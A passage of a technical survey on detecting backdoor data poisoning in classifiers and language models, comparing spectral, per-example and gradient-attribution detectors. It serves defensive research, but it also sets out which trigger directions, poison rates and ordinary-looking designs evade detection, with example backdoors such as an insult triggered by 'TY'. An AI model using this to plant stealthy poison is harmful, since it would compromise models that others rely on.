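An attacker can also adjust the distance by choosing a stronger or weaker trigger for the training examples. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study this choice for linear classifiers trained on data with about as many dimensions as examples. The attacker adds a trigger of strength *a* to a share ε of the training examples and switches their label, while the trigger strength at test time stays fixed. As *a* increases, attack success rises and then falls. When the training trigger is very strong, the classifier can fit the poisoned examples by responding to it only slightly, so it learns only a slight response.

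For squared error, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the learned response is

*Aa* / (*B* + *Ca*²),

where *A* and *C* are roughly proportional to ε when ε is small. The peak is at *a* = √(*B*/*C*), so the most effective strength grows roughly as 1/√ε, like the distance in Lemma 3.1. If the trigger also lies along one of the main directions of the clean data, the formulas imply that ε*a*² at the peak is at least as large as the clean variance in that direction. An attacker who tuned the trigger for maximum effect would therefore roughly double the variance there, or more, however low the poison rate.

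This would favour the defender, except that the most damaging trigger points in the direction in which the clean data vary least. Doubling the smallest variance rarely makes it the largest, so spectral signatures could still miss the poison. Whitening with an accurate clean covariance would expose it. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) similarly find that the best trigger points to where clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data occupy only part of the space, a trigger that points out of that part can be arbitrarily small and still succeed.

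Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, but their proofs do not cover networks that learn their own representations. They also hold the poison rate fixed as the dataset grows, so they do not address the case where the number of poisoned examples stays constant. They do not propose a detector.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a trade-off between undetectability and robustness, in which backdoors that are harder to detect tend to be easier to remove from the model. This helps a defender who repairs every model as a precaution, but not one who relies on finding the poison first.

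### Searching a smaller set

The defender can raise ε by searching only part of the data, such as one label at a time for a classifier. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, grouping by label cuts the distance in Lemma 3.1 from about 25σ to 8σ. For unlabelled text, the defender might narrow the set by source, date, topic or a suspicious kind of response, as the first stage of RFTC does.

Narrowing 100 million documents to 100,000 without losing any of the 250 poisoned ones would lower the noise threshold in 5,120 dimensions from 53σ to 9.5σ. In practice, the narrowing will lose some poison. If it keeps a share *f* of all documents and a share *r* of the poisoned ones, the threshold changes by a factor of *f*^(1/4) / *r*^(1/2), so it falls only if *r* is greater than √*f*. A filter that keeps 1% of the data therefore has to keep more than 10% of the poison to help when noise is the only obstacle.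 Where natural variation is the main obstacle, the filter helps if it raises the poison rate, so *r* only has to exceed *f*.

Reducing the number of dimensions has a similar effect. Keeping 50 of the 5,120 would lower the threshold for the full 100 million documents from 53σ to 17σ if those 50 contained all of Δ. But the searcher does not know Δ, and 50 randomly chosen directions would on average retain only about a tenth of its length, making detection much harder than with all 5,120.

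### Limits on every detector

The results so far apply to particular methods. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask what any method could achieve. The detector has to decide whether a dataset consists only of clean examples or also contains poison, with each case equally likely beforehand. Even a detector that knows exactly how clean and poisoned examples are distributed has an error probability of at least

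1/2 − (*k*/2) · TV,

where *k* is the expected poison count. TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With 250 poisoned examples and a TV of 0.001, the error is at least 37.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Once TV reaches 0.004, the bound is zero and rules nothing out.

The amount of clean data does not appear in this bound either. If poisoned examples never look like clean ones, the all-knowing detector needs to find just one, so it errs only when the dataset contains none. With an expected count of 10, the chance of that is below 0.01%, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion. Dilution is therefore a problem for detectors that must use group statistics to discover how poisoned examples differ from clean ones, and much less of a problem for a detector that is given this information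 in advance.

Real searchers usually don't know the attack in advance. Pichler and colleagues also consider a detector that knows the clean distribution perfectly but not the attack. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. If there are finitely many, success requires a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples, and even small images have far too many possible combinations of pixel values for that to be feasible. The theorem applies to detectors that must work against every attack whose distribution differs enough from the clean one, so it does not rule out a detector for a particular kind of attack. It also has an exception for poison that never overlaps with clean data.

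In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues also argue that a trigger is just another feature unless we make assumptions about the data or the attack, such as latent separability. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing any labels, which made the trained model more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to another image. The altered images are plausible and correctly labelled, so they can't be identified as poison individually. Similarly, adding a tennis ball to an image can make a model trained on the unaltered dataset answer "tennis ball".

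Manoj and Blum prove that training a backdoor-resistant classifier on poisoned data, without first searching for the poison, is nearly the same problem as filtering the poison out. Given enough clean examples, a procedure that filters out enough poison can be turned into one that learns a backdoor-resistant classifier, if poison makes up at most a third of the data. Conversely, a learner that tolerates a poison rate of 2ε can be turned into a filter for a rate of ε, if ε is at most one sixth. The equivalence applies to the amount of data needed, and extends to computing time only if the defender can efficiently train a model to withstand every allowed trigger. The filter needs to remove only enough poison for such training to work on the remaining data.

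Both theorems set only an upper limit on the poison rate, so they still apply when poison is rare. A correct classifier makes errors only on the poisoned examples, even when training tests it with every allowed trigger, so its worst-case error on the training set is at most ε. If ε is small, a model with equally low worst-case error must also resist the trigger on nearly all clean examples. More clean data therefore helps the defender, because each clean example counts as evidence against the backdoor. But the defender must know in advance every change a trigger could make, such as all changes below a certain size. No such list exists for a pretraining corpus, where the trigger could be a phrase, a date or a style of writing.

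## Scoring each example on its own

Spectral signatures and clustering only work when there are enough poisoned examples. The alternative is to choose in advance a property that poisoned examples should have and measure it in each example separately. A single poisoned example could then stand out as clearly among a million clean ones as among a hundred.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe this in *RPP* as the difference between sample-level and distribution-level signals. They tested activation clustering on versions of MNIST in which one class was larger than the others and the attacker relabelled images from the small classes as the large one. Recall was 62% when the large class was twice the size of the others, and 0.1% when it was 200 times their size.

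### How GradSentry works

GradSentry scores examples for fine-tuning a language model, using the model as it is before that training. It processes each example as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to the weights of the output layer, which turns the last representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate of the representation.
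2. Keep the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns to save computation. For Llama-2-7B, this leaves a matrix of 4,000 by 512.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strong the matrix is along each of its main directions.
4. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆, and compute the normalised entropy −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ / ln 16.
5. Flag the example if this score is above a threshold.

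The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The table shows the calculation for two shorter lists, with ln 4 in place of ln 16.

| Singular values | Shares | −Σ *p* ln *p* | Divided by ln 4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.68 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.280 | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.7, GradSentry would flag only the second. Doubling every singular value would leave the shares unchanged, so the score depends on the relative sizes of the singular values, not on the overall size of the gradient.

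Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher than clean ones because training on a poisoned example must both preserve the normal answer and link the trigger to the attacker's output. Training on a clean example mostly strengthens what the model already does, which takes changes in a few directions.

### Tests at poison rates from 1% to 90%

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each. The four triggers were rare tokens such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a film, words placed in different parts of the prompt, and a rewrite of the whole input in biblical style. At a poison rate of 10%, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. The attack success rate after training on the remaining data was 0%.

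Zhao and colleagues then varied the poison rate from 1% to 90%, and recall was 100% throughout. At 1%, these datasets contain 34 to 50 poisoned examples, fewer than in most tests of group-based detectors.

Precision was lower than recall. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 82% at poison rates of 5% or less. With perfect recall, that means a precision of about 70%, but F1 varied widely between datasets. At a 10% poison rate, it was above 99% on FreebaseQA and CoQA and about 97.5% on NQ, but only 70–73% on WebQA. More than four in ten of the examples flagged on WebQA were therefore clean.

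The gap would widen at lower poison rates. When neither dataset contained poison, GradSentry flagged 10.6% of WebQA's examples and 0.06% of FreebaseQA's. If those false-positive rates hold at a 1% poison rate, it would flag about 360 clean examples alongside the 34 poisoned ones in WebQA, but only three alongside the 50 in FreebaseQA.

### GraCeFul clusters the same gradients

Wu and colleagues' method, GraCeFul, also starts with each example's gradient at the output layer, but it then compares the examples with one another. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each gradient matrix as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result. Earlier research suggested that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary behaviour in the low frequencies. GraCeFul then reduces what remains to 32 dimensions, merges similar examples step by step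 until there are two clusters, and deletes the smaller one.

At a 10% poison rate, GraCeFul's recall was 87–89% on WebQA and at least 98% on the other datasets. The F1 scores imply that it deleted no clean examples in any of these tests, so it was more precise than GradSentry. It left about 40 poisoned examples in WebQA, but the attack success rate after training was 0%. CUBE, which clusters representations, found nearly all the poison in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but its precision was only 19–55%.

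The clustering methods did worse at extreme poison rates. When 5% or less of the data was poisoned, GradSentry's average F1 was well above theirs. When more than 50% was poisoned, GradSentry's average F1 was 98.8%, while theirs was 50% or lower. GraCeFul fails when most examples are poisoned because it treats the smaller cluster as the poisoned one, and that cluster is then the clean one.

It also did much worse in some translation tests. Chen and colleagues, who developed RFTC, found recall between 34% and 100% depending on the trigger and dataset. In the worst case, the attack success rate after filtering was 87%.

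The methods differed most on datasets with no poison. The table shows the share of each clean dataset that each method deleted.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebQA | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

GraCeFul always produces two clusters and deletes the smaller one, so it cannot identify a clean dataset. When there is no poison, the smaller cluster is a natural subgroup, which in WebQA was nearly half the data.

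### The threshold still depends on the group

GradSentry scores each example separately but sets the threshold using all the scores together. It places a small bell curve at every score and adds the curves up to get a smooth estimate of the distribution. If clean and poisoned examples form separate peaks, it sets the threshold at the lowest point between them.

A small number of poisoned examples may not form a second peak in the distribution of scores. If clean and poisoned scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the poisoned scores form their own peak only above a certain poison rate, which depends on how far apart the two averages are.

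| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Lowest poison rate with two peaks |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.02% |

Below these rates, the poisoned examples only add to the upper tail of the clean distribution. The smoothing widens both peaks, which raises the required rates somewhat.

When GradSentry finds no clear valley, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7, which Zhao and colleagues chose from their experiments. The best threshold was about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, about 0.75 for Llama-2-7B on three of the datasets, and about 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on WebQA. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore lower than necessary in many cases, which protects recall but flags more clean examples. That may explain why GradSentry deleted a tenth of the clean WebQA data. For Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, the fixed threshold leaves little margin before GradSentry misses poisoned examples.

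### How much of the signal comes from the output?

All four attacks taught the model the same conspicuous behaviour, ending its answer with an invitation to click on a malicious link. This probably explains much of GradSentry's success.

The gradient at the output layer is a sum with one term for each token that the model learns to predict:

Σₜ (*p*ₜ − *e*ₜ)*h*ₜᵀ.

Here *p*ₜ contains the model's predicted probabilities at position *t*, *e*ₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and *h*ₜ is the representation. Each term has rank one, so a sum of *T* terms has at most *T* nonzero singular values. If the training loss covers only the answer tokens, a three-token answer can score at most ln 3 / ln 16, or 0.40. The same answer followed by a 12-token message can score up to ln 15 / ln 16, or 0.98. The score may therefore partly measure answer length, although this effect would be weaker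 if the loss also covers the prompt.

The results fit this explanation. GradSentry found the Bible-style rewrites as reliably as the rare tokens, which suggests that the trigger contributes little to the score. Gradients from the model's last layers worked well, while those from the first layer were nearly useless. Zhao and colleagues say that the gradient of the malicious link dominates the score.

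Khilar's backdoor, which makes a model agree with a user's wrong guess about a capital city, would be a harder test. The poisoned answer is another city name, about as long as the correct one, so its gradient might look like that of an ordinary labelling error. The published tests don't include a similar backdoor.

*SpecGuard* (2026), a related method, shows how much this can matter. It looks for backdoors in a model already in use by checking whether the model's output departs from what a clean model would predict. The AUC was 0.946 when the backdoor produced a short fixed response, and detection also worked for longer and subtler outputs, such as insecure code. But the AUC fell to 0.572, close to chance, when the backdoor promoted a chosen brand in conversations about technology without any fixed wording. That backdoor was also less reliable, appearing on only 44% of triggered inputs.

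Text-based filters, too, can miss poisoned examples that look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on poisoned examples that resembled normal mathematics questions and answers, and most filters found none of them.

GradSentry remained effective against an attacker who knew how it worked and tried to dilute the signal, but that attacker still used the same malicious link. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs examples specifically to get low scores, and they limit their robustness claim accordingly.

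### Telltale follows each example through training

One can also measure how the model's error on an example changes during training. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), record this error after every epoch, or full pass through the data. No simple rule separates the curves of poisoned examples from those of clean ones. The error on poisoned images was lower than on clean images for an ordinary backdoor, but higher for Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels unchanged.

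Their method, Telltale, discards the part of each curve before training levels off and compresses the rest with a small neural network. It then applies a Fourier transform, which describes a curve by the strength and timing of its fluctuations. In one test, leaving out this transform lowered recall to 83% and raised the false-positive rate to 40%.

Telltale measures each example individually but still uses clustering to decide which ones to flag. It uses DBSCAN, which looks for dense groups, as CUBE's HDBSCAN does. With Gao and colleagues' settings, four points close together are enough to start a cluster, so the poisoned group can be very small. Because DBSCAN can return a single cluster, it does not have to split clean data. When the researchers tried *k*-means instead, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

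The abstract reports recall of at least 95.52% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.61%, but a few results in the paper fall outside these limits. Recall was 94.65% on recordings of spoken digits, and the false-positive rate was 1.24% on clean CIFAR-10 and 1.97% for an attack designed to make poisoned and clean representations overlap.

The lowest poison rate tested was 0.05%, or 25 of 50,000 images, in a test of Narcissus on CIFAR-10. Telltale found 24 of the 25, even though none had a wrong label. At the reported false-positive rate of 0.61%, it would also have flagged about 305 clean images, so about 7% of the flagged images would have been poisoned.

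Telltale would be hard to apply to large language models. The models in these experiments were small, and most trained for at least 50 epochs, which gives each example a long error curve. Fine-tuning a language model often takes only a few epochs (Zhao and colleagues used three), and pretraining usually goes through most of its data about once.

### RPP measures stability under noise

Randomised probability perturbation (RPP) works on image classifiers. It relies on the idea that if a trigger controls a model's answer, a little noise in the image should not change that answer much, whereas predictions for clean images should be less stable.

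The defender first trains a model on the suspect data. RPP then adds random noise to each image three times, records the largest change in any class's probability each time, and averages the three results to get the image's score. A low score is suspicious. To set the threshold, the defender scores a separate set of images known to be clean. With 100 such images and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest clean score.

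This threshold does not require a second peak or a minimum amount of poison, but the defender needs a trusted clean sample and a model that has already learned the backdoor. Lin and colleagues met the second condition in their main comparison by using attacks with success rates above 90%.

That comparison covered ten attacks on CIFAR-10. RPP's recall was 87–97% when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 52–100% when it was 100 times the size. Class imbalance therefore weakened RPP too, though less than most of the methods it was compared with. RPP's false-positive rate was between 3% and 25% in both settings.

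These false-positive rates are higher than the theoretical bound. With a target rate α and *n* clean images, the bound is α + 1/(*n* + 1), or 6.0% here, but the rate reached 31% in some other tests. The bound is an average over possible clean samples, so a single sample can exceed it by chance, but with 100 images, chance should move the rate by only about two percentage points. A more likely explanation is that the clean sample differs from the data under inspection. The model trained on the suspect images but not on the clean sample, so its predictions for the suspect images may be more stable, which would make them look more like poison.

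Lin and colleagues also present a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee that RPP will detect a trigger δ if its size satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ *s*(Φ⁻¹(*p* − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)).

In this formula, *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the attacker's label when the trigger is present. The RPP score of the poisoned image is at most ζ, and the chance that the model gives the attacker's label to a noisy image without the trigger is at most *q*. The theorem assumes, as above, that the sample is clean and the model has learned the backdoor. It also assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's label on a triggered image.

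The published proof does not establish the guarantee. It assumes a limit on the score and derives the inequality, which shows that a poisoned image with a low score must have a large trigger, but the guarantee requires the converse, that a large trigger always produces a low score. A large trigger that stops working when noise is added would satisfy the inequality and still get a high score. The evidence for RPP is therefore experimental and covers only images. Text has no direct equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel.

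### Escaping dilution but not false alarms

If the score and threshold stay the same, adding clean data does not lower a per-example detector's recall, but the number of false alarms grows in proportion to the clean data. Even GradSentry's lowest false-positive rate, 0.06%, would mean 60,000 false alarms in a corpus of 100 million clean documents. The number is also hard to predict, since GradSentry's false-positive rate on clean WebQA was nearly 180 times its rate on FreebaseQA, with the same model and method. False alarms are not necessarily random, either. Gao and colleagues examined the clean images that Telltale had flagged in two tests and found that the model misclassified about 59% of them. Deleting everything flagged could therefore remove many of the unusual examples that are hardest for a model to learn.

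## Influence functions and gradient-based attribution

The detectors described so far work without knowing what the backdoor does. Training-data attribution starts from a query, which consists of a triggered input and the model's bad output. A gradient computed from the query can supply a direction in which poisoned examples differ from clean ones. In theory, this should help a great deal when poison is rare, because knowing the direction lets a searcher find poisoned examples that differ much less from clean ones. In the most direct test on a language-model backdoor, however, most gradient-based methods did little better than guessing.

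### From one example's weight to one output

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise the model's average error *L* over *n* examples. Now give example *i* a little extra weight *w*, so that training minimises

(1/*n*) Σⱼ *L*(*z*ⱼ, θ) + *w* *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ).

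At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. A small increase d*w* adds *g*ᵢ d*w* to the gradient, where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the error on example *i*. The parameters have to move by some dθ to bring the total back to zero. That move changes the gradient by *H* dθ, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average error. The two changes cancel when *H* dθ = −*g*ᵢ d*w*, so

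dθ/d*w* = −*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ.

A small move dθ changes the error on the query by *g*_q · dθ, where *g*_q is the query's gradient. The influence of example *i* on the query is therefore

−*g*_qᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ.

Removing an example amounts to setting *w* to −1/*n*, which changes the query's error by about *g*_qᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ / *n*. If the query contains the bad output, removing a poisoned example should raise this error, because the model would assign the bad output a lower probability. The searcher therefore ranks the training examples by *g*_qᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ and reads the highest-scoring ones first.

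Koh and Liang interpret the Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples. If few of them constrain the parameters in some direction, the curvature in that direction is low and one example can have a large effect. This should make poisoned examples easier to find when the trigger is an odd phrase that clean examples never contain.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the error is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point. Neither assumption holds for neural networks in general. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a logistic regression for handwritten digits, where both assumptions are reasonable. They removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained, and the estimates closely matched the measured changes.

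### A backdoor with one parameter

Suppose a single parameter θ controls a model's response to a trigger, and the model gives the attacker's output with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)). Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't affect θ. Training minimises the total error on the *k* poisoned examples, *k* ln(1 + *e*^(−θ)), plus a penalty of θ²/2 that keeps θ small.

Let *s* be the probability that the model fails to give the attacker's output. Every poisoned example has the gradient −*s*, and so does the query, which is another triggered input with the attacker's output. The curvature of the total is *ks*(1 − *s*) + 1. Removing one poisoned example should therefore raise the query's error by about

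*s*² / (*ks*(1 − *s*) + 1).

With ten poisoned examples, training ends at θ = 1.63 and *s* = 0.163, and the formula gives an estimated increase of 0.0113. Retraining with nine gives a true increase of 0.0122. The table shows the same calculation for other poison counts and compares the sum of the individual estimates with the effect of removing all the poison.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Remove one, estimate | Remove one, true | Remove all, sum of estimates | Remove all, true |
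|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 0.130 | 0.181 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 84% | 0.0113 | 0.0122 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.00027 | 0.00027 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

A poisoned example has almost 500 times as much influence when it is the only one as when it is one of 100. When there are 100, the model learns them so well that each has a tiny gradient, and if one were removed, the other 99 would preserve the backdoor. Each example's influence score therefore rises as the poison count falls, whereas covariance signals weaken.

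Clean examples in this model score exactly zero, so a poisoned example would rank first even with a score of 0.00027. In a real network, clean and poisoned examples share parameters, and clean scores are not zero. Poisoned examples could then rank below clean ones if the model has learned the backdoor thoroughly.

### Cheaper approximations

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10^19 entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it. They calculate *H*⁻¹*g*_q once for each query, using only Hessian-vector products, and then multiply the result by each example's gradient. This still takes a lot of computation for a language model, and most later methods simplify either the curvature or the gradients.

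EK-FAC approximates each layer's curvature separately with two small matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 2.8 × 10^14 entries with two matrices of 17 million entries each and a correction of the same size. Grosse and colleagues used this approximation in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models.

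TracIn, from 2020, drops the curvature altogether and follows the training run instead. A training step on example *i* with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η*g*ᵢ, which lowers the query's error by about η *g*ᵢ · *g*_q. Adding this up over every step in which the model trained on the example gives its score. A common variant evaluates all examples at a few saved checkpoints:

score = Σₜ ηₜ *g*ᵢ(*t*) · *g*_q(*t*).

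TRAK (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which produces a vector with far fewer entries while roughly preserving dot products. LESS (2024) also uses random projection, but it compares gradients by cosine similarity, so their magnitudes don't matter. Projection introduces random error, which can be a problem when poison is rare. With 8,192 dimensions, a typical setting for LESS, the error in the cosine similarity of two unrelated gradients is about 0.011. Among a million clean examples, the largest error would be around 0.05, which could hide a poisoned example that resembles the query only weakly.

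LoRIF, from 2026, compresses the gradients much further, as Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Follow the Gradient*. A layer's gradient is a sum over tokens, where each term is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. LoRIF projects both factors down to 32 numbers each before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient. It then approximates the resulting 32-by-32 matrix as the product of two vectors, which leaves 64 numbers to store for each layer, compared with 17 million in the full gradient for the layer in the EK-FAC example.

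Reddy and colleagues simplify this further in SimpleLoRIF by dropping the curvature correction, because they need only a ranking, and computing gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. In a trial on mathematics questions, using four blocks cut the running time by 92% compared with using all of them, while using two gave noticeably worse results. On eight H100 GPUs, the method processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour. At that speed, 100 million examples of similar length would take four to five days, so computing time need not rule out a gradient search of a large dataset.

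### The low-loss penalty

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trained image classifiers to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. A classifier trained without the zeros assigned handwritten digits to the two classes almost at random, while one trained with them always classified a zero as an aeroplane. Tracing that prediction back to the training data should have been easy, because the 150 images were plainly responsible and the query was another zero.

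One study trained 30 networks and compared four standard attribution methods. None consistently ranked the images of zeros among the five most influential, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest. Methods that follow the training run, such as TracIn, did better than those that use only the final model, but they still performed poorly.

The cause was the same as in the one-parameter example. The networks soon learned the zeros so well that their error on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on photographs. An example's gradient is roughly proportional to the model's remaining error on it, so the zeros had tiny gradients and low scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It particularly affects working backdoors because models tend to learn a trigger quickly and confidently.

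Their remedy, renormalised influence, divides each gradient by its own length. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, this gives

score = Σₜ ηₜ cos(*g*ᵢ(*t*), *g*_q(*t*)),

so a well-learned example counts as much as a badly learned one if its gradient points the same way. Renormalisation improved the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for every method, by as much as 25 times, and the top five images were now consistently zeros. In further tests on images, speech and text, the method often found all the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones.

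A refined version rescales each layer's gradient separately. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half the length of the query's gradient. Rescaling the whole gradient by a single factor would therefore give little weight to evidence of the backdoor in the layers between them.

### The test on language models

Li and colleagues created a backdoor by taking 5,000 general instructions, putting "TY" in front of 250 of them and inserting an insult into the matching responses. They fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the result, and the backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered inputs in all three. They then used triggered inputs as queries and ranked the training examples with each attribution method.

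Their own method, RepT, looks at the model's representations instead of its parameters. It works like this:

1. Choose a layer, usually the one where the representation differs most from that of the layer before.
2. For each training example, record the representation of the last token of the prompt.
3. Record the gradient of the error with respect to the representation at the first token of the response. This describes how the representation would have to change to start the response as given.
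4. Join the two vectors, and compare them with those of the query by cosine similarity.

The table gives the range of AUPRC across the three models. The harmful-data test also had 250 bad examples among 5,000, but these were openly harmful requests with compliant answers and no trigger. In the factual-error tests, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a single mistake, either giving "Na" as the symbol for silver or naming Korea instead of Canada.

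| Method | Backdoor | Harmful data | Factual errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Influence functions | 0.04–0.06 | 0.09–0.22 | 0.41–0.66 |
| TracIn | 0.05–0.07 | 0.12–0.26 | 0.54–0.74 |
| LESS | 0.05–0.11 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.25–0.51 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |

On Llama-2-7B, influence functions and TracIn both scored 0.06 on the backdoor and LESS scored 0.09, while RepT's ranking was essentially perfect. The poison rate can't explain the low scores, since LESS did far better on harmful data at the same rate. The type of poison evidently mattered more. The backdoor examples came from the same pool of instructions as the clean ones and differed only by a prefix and an insult. The factual errors concerned one metal or one country, so they already differed from general instructions in subject.

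Li and colleagues propose two reasons for the weak results. First, a parameter gradient spreads the effect of one example over billions of weights, so the gradient is mostly noise. Second, the gradient is averaged over the response's tokens, and short responses tend to have gradients with larger norms, so methods that use dot products favour short responses whatever they contain. This bias may have helped influence functions and TracIn with the factual errors, where the faulty answers were single sentences.

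Response length cannot be the whole explanation, because LESS ignores gradient magnitude and still failed on the backdoor. The low-loss penalty may explain the rest, though nobody tested this. Once a model gives the insult almost every time, the insult's tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Most of the gradient then comes from the ordinary text around them, which resembles the text of clean examples. Rescaling the whole gradient would not change these proportions.

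RepT may have succeeded by finding similar prompts rather than by estimating influence. Every poisoned example and every query started with "TY", and no clean example did. A model with a working backdoor has to represent that prefix somehow, so a method that looks for similar representations could group the triggered prompts without measuring what caused the output. That wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to find poison, but RepT might do worse if clean examples also contained the trigger.

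Li and colleagues didn't test the backdoor at lower poison rates. As with other per-example scores, adding clean data need not lower RepT's recall but would add false positives. On Llama-2-7B, an average of 249.5 of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned, so about 0.01% of the clean examples ranked in the top 250. At the same rate, 100 million clean documents would produce about 10,000 false positives.

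RepT is also faster than influence functions, taking 22 minutes instead of 20 hours in the harmful-data test with Llama-2-7B. It stores about 14 kilobytes per example, or 1.4 terabytes for 100 million examples. Li and colleagues think searching a full pretraining corpus is possible in principle but would be a considerable engineering problem.

RepT can also score individual tokens in long documents by comparing the gradient at each token of a training example with the gradients of the query's response. In one case from the silver experiment, this picked out "Na" in the training example. Token scoring could help locate poison in web comments, but Li and colleagues demonstrated it only on short answers.

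### When the bad output looks nothing like the data

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues used such answers from two affected models as a harder kind of query, trying to separate 6,000 insecure coding examples from 6,000 closely matched secure ones.

The ROC-AUC was 0.60 for a Qwen model and 0.87 for a Mistral model. Gradients can therefore connect a harmful answer to training data that shares none of its words or subject matter, although the connection was weak in the Qwen model. The experiment had no trigger, and half of the examples were insecure.

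When poison is rare, even an AUC of 0.87 would leave many clean examples to read. If both groups' scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, about 6% of clean examples would score above the median poisoned one, so finding half of the poison in a million examples would require reading about 60,000 of them. At an AUC of 0.60, it would require reading over 350,000.

### Agreement between methods

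Running several attribution methods and comparing the results may not give a searcher much more confidence, because different kinds of methods can rank examples very differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five datasets. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, internal states, separate text-embedding models and word overlap. Methods in the same family tended to capture similar relationships between examples, but there was little agreement across families. The rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated.

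Even within the gradient family, scores from plain gradient similarity and the influence function hardly correlated on average. Yet when Schoenegger and Roth fitted a simple predictor for each query, one method's scores predicted well which of two examples the other method would rank higher. The predictor could only keep or reverse the first method's order, so the two methods probably agreed on some queries and gave roughly opposite orders on others. If one method ranked the poison at the top, an opposite order would put it at the bottom.

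The study had no training examples known to be responsible, so it can't show which family of methods is right. It does suggest that it is risky to narrow the data with a low-compute method from one family before applying a high-compute method from another, since the first might discard the examples the second would have ranked highest.

### Do high scores predict the effect of deletion?

The influence formula predicts the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, checked this prediction in four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied refusals to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such refusals, then took the 2.5% predicted to encourage these refusals most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage them most.

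Deleting these examples or doubling their weight before retraining had weak and inconsistent effects. Some changes went in the opposite direction to the scores' predictions, and using larger or smaller weights didn't help. But the scores had identified relevant examples, because when the researchers kept the same prompts and rewrote the responses, behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction, and by more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples.

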